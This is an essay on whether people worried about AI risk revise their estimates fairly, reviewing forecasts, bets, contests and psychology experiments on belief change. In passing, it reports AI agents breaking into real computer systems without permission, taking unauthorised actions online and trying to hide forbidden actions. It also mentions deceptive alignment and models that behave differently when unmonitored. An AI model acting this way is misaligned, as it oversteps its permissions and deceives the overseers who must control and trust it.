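Interpretability researchers try to find out what happens inside an AI model. In April 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that the company wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. Anthropic's interpretability team had mainly worked on breaking networks down into parts people can understand and explaining how those parts produce a model's behaviour.

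In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced in December that over the past year the team had moved away from seeking a complete account of a model's mechanisms, which had proved difficult. The team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons are mostly alarming. Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write catches less. They have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and someone needed to find out why.

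Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, as Smith and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team gave up what it called "ambitious reverse-engineering" to work on problems where it could measure whether its methods helped.

Both teams abandoned a plan they had put years into, which deserves some credit. But giving up a method is much easier than giving up the reason for using it, and a researcher who believes the danger is growing has good reason to drop slow work for faster work. Some tools worked and others didn't, and that is probably enough to explain why the teams changed plans.

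Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, revised his views in a hopeful direction in October 2026. Many researchers had concluded that networks use the same neurons for unrelated concepts, which would make the networks very hard to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that the field, "including me", misread the evidence. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model. He reports that after some ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data, 99–100% of that layer's neurons are easy to interpret.

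If he is right, people may be able to check a model for deception more directly than they had expected, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind may have cut back the ambitious plan too early. He calls it a working hypothesis, and his employer would benefit if networks turned out to be readable. Still, he has publicly decided that a problem he had worked on was less bad than he thought. The reaction of the safety communities over the next year or two would be worth studying, because the evidence is reassuring and other laboratories can check it.

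### Two warnings that failed

In 1999 Yudkowsky, who was about 20, guessed that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 at the latest. He thought it virtually certain that someone would misuse it, and that it would be powerful enough to destroy the planet. He proposed building a superintelligence first. Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, collected this and other early forecasts in a 2022 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, in which he argued that people defer to Yudkowsky too much.

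The nanotechnology didn't arrive, but by 2010 Yudkowsky had already abandoned the plan that went with it. In the early 2000s he decided that a superintelligence would not automatically be kind, and that rushing to build one would therefore be a disaster. He later wrote at length about his earlier mistake. He has also told readers to treat anything he wrote before 2002 as the work of a different person with the same name.

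Few people reverse themselves so completely on the purpose of an institute they have just founded. He replaced a hopeful belief, that superintelligence would save everyone, with a frightening one, but he still thought that the world was in danger and that he had to help save it. Disowning a younger self is reasonable enough at 20, but the forecast remains part of his record. Readers deciding how far to trust his later forecasts should give the early miss a little weight, though less than if he had made it at 40.

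The other warning came from a company, OpenAI, which announced a language model called GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions in stages. In November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far, it released the full one.

OpenAI could also fairly say that it was only being careful, since a safe trip doesn't make wearing a seat belt a mistake. But that defence makes the warning hard to score. If one person had put the chance of serious misuse by November at 10% and another at 90%, the quiet nine months would favour the first by 9 to 1. OpenAI gave no such figure, so nobody can say how wrong it was.

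One case involves a change of theory and the other an experiment that was easy to run, and both can be explained without moral identity. The cases also show why failed warnings are hard to learn from. Either the person who gave the warning had changed their view before it failed, or the warning had no probability attached.

### When the evidence favours the worried

A high estimate of AI risk that never falls is weak evidence of a closed mind in 2026, though critics sometimes treat it as a sign of one, because so much of the news was bad. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to *Fortune*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which the company's Claude models got into real computer systems without permission, and a fourth, during testing by the UK AI Security Institute, in which a model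 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The company blamed its own operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

Suppose a fair reader starts the year with a probability of 20%, then sees six alarming items with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each and two reassuring items with a ratio of 1/1.5 each. A biased reader sees the same items but gives the reassuring ones half weight, which changes their ratios to about 0.82 each.

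fair reader: 1/4 × 1.5⁶ × (1/1.5)² ≈ 1.27, a probability of 56%

biased reader: 1/4 × 1.5⁶ × 0.82² ≈ 1.9, a probability of 65%

Both estimates rise sharply, and with figures this rough no outsider could tell which reader was biased. In a year like that, a worried person who weighed the evidence fairly should become more worried. Someone who stayed at 20% would have been slow to accept alarming evidence, which is the opposite of what critics accuse safety researchers of. Sceptics and developers faced the hardest test of openness in 2026.

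A worried person's response to good news in a bad year is more revealing. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), Joe Benton cites an attack by hundreds of OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. He accepts that Anthropic hadn't had an incident as severe, and attributes this partly to luck. He may be right, since one company's record over a few months is a small sample. But someone who treated every incident as evidence of risk and dismissed the absence of incidents as luck could only ever raise their estimate of the risk. By saying "partly", Benton leaves room for the absence of a severe incident to lower his.

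The incidents are also an unrepresentative sample. The Claude models in Anthropic's four cases ran without their usual cyber safeguards because evaluators wanted to see what the models could do. Companies seldom report on the far larger number of agents that behave well, so a reader needs the rate of misbehaviour as well as the list of incidents. Anyone who dismisses good behaviour in today's models as evidence can't consistently count these incidents as evidence either.

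Periods with more good news make a better test. In *How did you update on AI safety in 2023*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, one member said their p(doom) had gone down moderately because the public and politicians had begun to take the danger seriously. ChatGPT had also made them "much more optimistic" about training an AI to behave reasonably in normal situations. They had become more worried about cyber-attacks and about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. They also said they no longer feared that the AI safety community were "cranks", now that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of deep learning, had spoken up.

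That list comes from one volunteer in one thread, and people who have changed their minds are more likely to answer such a question. But its updates are mixed, some of them reassuring, and the writer says "we" about the community. Dalrymple cut his estimate by much more in January 2026, before most of the published incidents. Researchers looking for resistance should look at who did not change their views in months like those.

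### Can anything count against it?

Another charge is that no evidence could refute the belief. Barnett repeated this charge in 2025 with his two co-founders at Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) complains that Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* should be full of evidence that everyone will die but is not. The three founders begin by noting that critics say their work will destroy the world, so they too have a moral stake in the answer.

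Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* makes a similar point by contrasting p(doom), which can't be calculated from records of past cases, with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant. In 1662 Graunt worked out from parish records that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before they were six, and anyone with the same records could check his sums.

Defenders have several answers. One reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that they had ruled out every kind of argument except the kind they preferred. Yudkowsky and Soares say an outcome can be predictable even if the path to it isn't, as when an ice cube melts in hot water. Others point out that a belief is only testable against a rival. Suppose one person thinks AI will surpass us and then kill us, and another thinks it will surpass us and do no harm. Both expected people to be alive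 in 2026, so our survival so far has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves both views equally untested.

This last answer is correct as far as it goes, and it rebuts the crude version of the charge, that doom must be false because it hasn't happened. But it also makes great confidence harder to justify on either side. If most of the decisive evidence won't arrive until it is too late, that is a reason for wide uncertainty, which makes 20% easier to defend than 99% or 0.01%. Pessimists and optimists also disagree about many things that will happen earlier, such as whether safety training will keep working as models improve. A pessimist can answer the charge by naming one of these and saying how the outcome would change their estimate.

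Some people have done this, and the participants in the adversarial collaboration did it formally. In the thread under Barnett's post, Vojta Kovarik wrote that he would update if developers could, without adding filters on inputs and outputs, make language models impossible to jailbreak (trick into breaking their rules). That is a good answer because other people can check it and it might happen before anything terrible does. Another commenter, Max H, said that being an emulation of a whole human brain would be enough to convince him that an AI really cared about something. He had thought about it seriously, but his answer offers very little to someone who wants to know which results from today's models would reassure him. In a footnote, Barnett offered to bet against anyone who doubted that AI systems would soon tell good outcomes from bad about as reliably as people do.

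The most public argument of autumn 2026, between Scott Alexander and the psychologist Steven Pinker, went less well. According to *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a parody in Rand's voice, Alexander puts the chance of AI killing everyone at 25–30%, and Pinker has dismissed such figures as "moods with decimal points". The parody's Rand notices that both men think AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable" and joked that he had only proposed a debate because duels are illegal. He did respond to Pinker's arguments, but said he was doing it out of obligation.

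The insult has no bearing on whether 25–30% is right, and Alexander may well be willing to revise that estimate. But he has told a large audience that his opponent's writing is a matter of honour. If reassuring evidence arrives next year, he will have to say that a man he accused of behaving badly was nearer the truth, which is harder than writing a new number. Pinker would have a similar problem if he decided that the moods had been about right.

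## Trials of ways to help committed people update

Alexander or Pinker might concede a point more easily if less of their self-respect depended on having been right. Psychologists have tested a way to reduce that dependence, along with several other ways to help people accept unwelcome evidence. Most of the participants were students and online volunteers, not AI safety researchers.

### Protecting people's self-respect

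According to self-affirmation theory, people defend some beliefs because giving them up would make them think less of themselves. The theory also holds that people can give up such a belief more easily when they have just remembered another reason to be proud. Cohen, Aronson and Steele (2000), in *When Beliefs Yield to Evidence*, tested this on students with strong views about capital punishment.

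In the first experiment, 72 students wrote either about a quality they valued in themselves, such as a sense of humour, or about everything they had eaten and drunk in the past 48 hours. Each then read an invented scientific report that contradicted their view on capital punishment. Those who had written about a valued quality responded more favourably to the report, but their attitudes moved hardly any further than the other group's (1.74 points against 1.56 on a 13-point scale).

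The second experiment, with 80 students, used flattery. After a test of "social perceptiveness", the experimenter told half that they had scored in the top 5% and gave the rest no result. On a seven-point scale, 62% of the flattered students then moved at least two points towards the report, compared with 40% of the others.

Opponents of the death penalty changed their views less than supporters did in both experiments. Cohen and colleagues suggest that opposition may come from moral conviction, which scientific evidence doesn't address. But the two sides read different reports, and the one given to supporters may have been more persuasive.

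Later results are discouraging. Eight research teams pooled 11 experiments on self-affirmation in politics, some of them previously unpublished, with outcomes including factual beliefs, belief in conspiracy theories and dislike of the other party. The theory predicts that affirmation should help most when people feel threatened, as strong partisans might. The teams' pooled estimate of this extra benefit was zero, with a margin of error of about 1% of the scale. They had adapted the method to new questions instead of copying earlier studies, so they may have left out something that makes it work. But many of the earlier successes came from small samples, and self-affirmation now looks like a weak tool for politics at best.

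Even the successful trials are hard to interpret, because a student who shifts further towards an invented report's conclusion may be more open-minded or just easier to persuade. Researchers could distinguish the two by giving people one sound report and one with a serious flaw. A good remedy would make people more willing to accept the sound report but no more willing to accept the flawed one.

A safety team could still easily try self-affirmation by having everyone write for ten minutes about a friendship or a hobby before they discuss a paper that is reassuring about AI risk. The writing should be unrelated to AI, because praising people for having seen the danger early would give them more reason to defend the belief.

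### Reflection and clearer numbers

Another approach is to make people compare new evidence with what they already think. O'Leary and Fletcher (2024), in *Thinking about Believing*, asked 155 students whether scientists should be able to modify human DNA, then gave each of them a passage arguing against their view. Half answered questions about how the passage differed from their beliefs and how convincing it was, and the other half answered questions about its grammar and style.

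On a six-point scale, the first group moved 0.82 points towards the passage and the second group moved 0.47. If reflection made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in 18, so the result narrowly misses the usual one-in-20 threshold for statistical significance. More than half of the students who reflected on their beliefs didn't move.

O'Leary and Fletcher chose a topic that few people build an identity around, and they measured opinions only once afterwards, in the same session. The question was also what scientists should be allowed to do, and the passage against gene editing asked readers to imagine the Nazis with the technology, which is a moral argument more than evidence about what will happen. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about how people revise probability estimates. Students who rated themselves as good at monitoring their own thinking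 were no more likely to change their minds, so a safety researcher's confidence in their own self-awareness should be treated as weak evidence that they are open to changing their mind.

Reflection is at least easy to add to a reading group. Before discussing a paper, members could write down what they had expected it to find, how the result differs, and how much they should change their estimate. They would have to do this for both alarming and reassuring papers, or they would be scrutinising only one side.

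People can also get the answer wrong because working it out takes effort. *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues, 2025) adapted Kahan's table for two experiments with about 1,000 British residents each. The new table showed whether support for Islamic extremism had risen or fallen in German towns that relaxed their rules on Muslim prayer rooms. The researchers compared participants who scored high and low on a scale of right-wing authoritarianism, which covers attitudes to authority and tradition.

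Everyone saw the table twice. In the first experiment, the second showing came with a written explanation of how to calculate the percentages. Overall accuracy improved, but the researchers couldn't show that the bias had shrunk. In the second experiment, they put the percentages in the table itself. These are the shares of people who gave the correct answer:

| | Before percentages | With percentages |
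|---|---|---|
| High scorers, unwelcome answer | 31% | 62% |
| High scorers, welcome answer | 64% | 64% |
| Low scorers, unwelcome answer | 47% | 74% |
| Low scorers, welcome answer | 66% | 87% |

The gap between welcome and unwelcome answers fell from 33 points to 2 among high scorers, and from 19 to 13 among low scorers. But each percentage is based on only about 40 people, and no group saw the original table twice without help, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

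AI companies could apply this when they report how their models behave. Suppose a model trained with a new safety method misbehaves in 40 of 1,000 tests, and one trained without it in 15 of 250. A worried reader may notice that 40 is more than 15. Printing the rates, 4% and 6%, beside the counts would make it easier for that reader to see that the method seems to help. A bare table also avoids the kind of moral language that raised people's moral conviction in Kodapanakkal's experiments. But no table can show what a fall from 6% to 4% implies about much more powerful systems.

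### Answering a person's own reasons

Most attempts at persuasion give everyone the same arguments, which may not address a particular person's reasons for a belief. A language model can respond to those reasons. In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that conversations with a language model reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20% on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months.

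One possible explanation was that people accept arguments from a machine that they wouldn't accept from a human opponent. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 955 people. Each described either a conspiracy theory they believed or another belief that most experts would reject, and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then had a short conversation with GPT-4o, which argued against the belief. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an expert.

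Confidence fell by 10 points for conspiracy theories and by 5 points for the other beliefs. The label made no detectable difference. In the "expert" group, 45% later wrote about the speaker in a way that showed they thought it was human, while 21% suspected an AI. The rest wrote too little to tell.

The average believer in a conspiracy theory went from about 85 to 75. If we treat those ratings as one person's probabilities, the conversation had this effect:

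odds afterwards / odds before = (0.75 / 0.25) / (0.85 / 0.15) ≈ 0.53

A few minutes of argument moved people about as far as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1/2 should. The results count against the idea that people ignore facts whenever a belief matters to them. Psychologists have often described conspiracy theories as nearly immune to facts, because believers want them to be true or treat contrary evidence as part of the cover-up, but that can't fully explain why people hold on to them, since better facts helped. Some people who seem closed-minded may just never have heard a good answer to their particular reason for believing.

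Boissin and colleagues didn't measure whether the beliefs were part of anyone's identity. A person can be 85% sure that a government hid something without feeling that a good person must think so. The most committed believers may have moved least, and the average change wouldn't show this. The study also had no group that chatted about something unrelated, and it kept only people who started out at least 50% confident. People picked for high ratings tend to give slightly lower ones the second time, regardless of what happens in between.

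A bigger difficulty in using this method for AI risk is that a model could produce fluent arguments for either a 1% or a 50% chance of catastrophe, so a change of mind would show only that the model was persuasive. For most popular conspiracy theories, a model can draw on plenty of solid evidence that they are false. Companies with a stake in the answer also build these models, and a worried person might reasonably distrust an AI's arguments that AI is safe. A fairer trial would randomly assign worried people and sceptics to a model arguing that the danger is higher or lower than they think, and have people from both sides check its facts first.

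### Designing the test with an opponent

Adversarial collaborations make opponents agree on a fair test before either knows the result, which leaves the loser fewer excuses.

*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed 29 scholars who had worked on 13 adversarial collaborations. Only about a third reported that anyone's beliefs had shifted, and one participant said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". The most common answer to whether beliefs had shifted was that it was complicated, which often meant that each side had learned when its own theory held and when the other's did.

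None of the 29 respondents said that the results favoured their opponent's view over their own, and five complained that their opponent hadn't changed their views enough. Some respondents were probably biased towards their own views. But people whose theories did well may also have been more willing to answer the survey, and all the respondents came from projects that had finished or nearly finished. Nobody measured their beliefs before and after, so even the one-third of respondents who reported a change were relying on memory.

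The collaborations helped the research more than they changed minds. Most participants thought the joint work was better than their other research, none thought it was worse, and 27 would consider doing it again. They recommended having a neutral arbiter and writing down predictions, including what each person would believe after each possible result. They also advised bringing in junior researchers, who have less invested in the old theories.

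The AI risk collaboration of 2023 used some of these methods and changed both sides' views only slightly, but its participants mostly argued about existing evidence. A safety researcher and an optimist could instead design an experiment together, for example to test whether a model that behaves well in training still does so when its inputs suggest it isn't being monitored. If the best-known figures on each side won't take part, their less committed colleagues could.

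### Bets and prizes

A bet gives people a financial reason to state what they actually believe. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues found in 2015 that small payments for correct answers, or for admitting ignorance, sharply narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans on factual questions about politics. Some answers that look like biased beliefs are therefore probably people expressing support for their own side.

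Betting on human extinction is awkward because a winning pessimist can't collect. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan got round this by paying Yudkowsky $100 immediately. Yudkowsky must repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 2030. That is about 5.5% annual interest above inflation, similar to a fairly ordinary loan, so someone who needed cash might accept the bet without expecting the world to end. Bets on nearer events, such as how models will do in a particular test, are better evidence of what people believe, provided both sides accept the event as relevant.

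People can also publish what it would take to change their minds, and offer a reward to anyone who manages it. The Future Fund, a charity backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, did this in 2022. Nick Beckstead, who then worked there, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from losing control of AI at 15%, assuming that someone builds human-level AI by 2070. The fund offered large prizes for published analysis that moved this estimate far enough. The last column gives the likelihood ratio the analysis would have needed:

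| Prize | New estimate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 7% | 1/2.3 |
| $500,000 | 35% | 3.1 |
| $1.5 million | below 3% | less than 1/5.7 |
| $1.5 million | above 75% | more than 17 |

By this measure, a critic who thought the fund was too worried had an easier task than one who thought it wasn't worried enough. This is to the fund's credit, since it had already spent tens of millions of dollars on the problem. Beckstead accepted that entrants might doubt whether people who had spent so much would admit a mistake, so a panel of superforecasters was to check the fund's decisions and could award extra prizes.

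The fund was less clear about which evidence would change its mind. In the announcement, it wrote "We don't know" about what could substantially alter its views, and then described the kind of argument it found persuasive. Critics could see how far the judges' views had to move, but couldn't point to a result that would oblige the judges to change them. The scheme never got a proper test because FTX went bankrupt before the deadline. Beckstead, who had left the fund, wrote that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid.

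Open Philanthropy had welcomed that competition and said it too wanted to "continually test our arguments about AI". It launched its own in March 2023 and received 135 entries. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) lists six winners, who shared $225,000. One of the two first prizes went to an essay arguing that financial markets weren't pricing in transformative AI within 30 years. A second-place prize went to David Wheaton for "Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default". The foundation gave another $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its persuasion tournament, which it called the best recent challenge to its view of AI.

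One reader asked how much less worried the foundation now was. Schukraft replied that staff held a range of opinions, and that even among the judges he "wouldn't interpret these entries as collectively moving our views a ton". Another reader asked whether any entry had changed a judge's mind in the ways the contest was meant to reward. The announcement includes no estimates from before or after the contest.

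The judges gave some prizes for clear arguments whose conclusions they rejected, and they may have known many of the arguments already. These are reasons to doubt a criticism one could make, that the foundation paid for the best objections it could find and then carried on as before. Several readers also thought the essay about markets was weak. Investors might have failed to take advanced AI seriously, in which case their behaviour is weak evidence about whether it is coming.

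The contest shows that a major funder of AI safety work was willing to reward people who disagreed with it, but not whether the judges updated as far as they should have. The judges could have provided more evidence on this by privately recording an estimate before and after reading each finalist's entry, then publishing the figures without names. An AI company could run a similar contest for the best arguments that its products are more dangerous than it thinks.

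### Making honest revision something to be proud of

These remedies mostly try to weaken or get around people's attachment to a belief. In *The Scout Mindset* (2021), Julia Galef, who co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, instead suggests changing what people take pride in. She compares people who defend their beliefs to soldiers, and people who try to see what is really there to scouts. She advises people to take pride in being scouts and hold their other identities lightly. Scouts can take pride in unwelcome findings, because a scout who discovers that a bridge has collapsed has done the job well even if everyone hoped to cross it.

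If this works, an AI safety researcher who lowers her estimate of the risk keeps her self-respect, because she has lived up to an ideal that matters more to her than the belief did. This ideal resembles the moralized rationality that Ståhl and colleagues measured, though a scout could be proud of her own honesty without condemning other people's mistakes.

The danger is that people learn to display revisions instead of making them. Someone who has believed 25% all along could announce 40%, wait a few months, and win praise for coming down to 25%. Others could revise only beliefs they can easily give up, such as the year they expect some new ability to arrive, and leave alone the beliefs their careers depend on.

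Groups can discourage this by rewarding accuracy instead of the number of revisions. The Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts, is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and what happened (1 if the event occurs, 0 if not), so lower is better. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that a model will fail a safety test, but says 60% so that she can revise it later. If the group scores her first forecast, she should expect:

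honest forecast of 30%: 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21

exaggerated forecast of 60%: 0.3 × 0.4² + 0.7 × 0.6² = 0.30

A forecaster whose predictions are scored does worse on average by exaggerating. But scoring works only for questions that get an answer, so it can't directly check anyone's estimate of a catastrophe by 2100.

Galef supports her proposal with examples and psychological research, but none of the experiments described here tested a scout identity. Researchers could test one by recruiting AI safety reading groups and groups at AI companies, then randomly assigning half of each kind to spend a few months discussing and praising honest changes of mind. Everyone would then privately estimate the risk before and after reading sound reassuring evidence, equally sound alarming evidence, and a paper with a serious flaw. If the practice worked, members of the assigned groups would change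 their estimates more than the others after reading sound evidence they didn't welcome, but no more than the others after reading the flawed paper. If they announced more changes of mind in meetings but answered the private questions just as the other groups did, the practice would only have changed what they said to impress each other.
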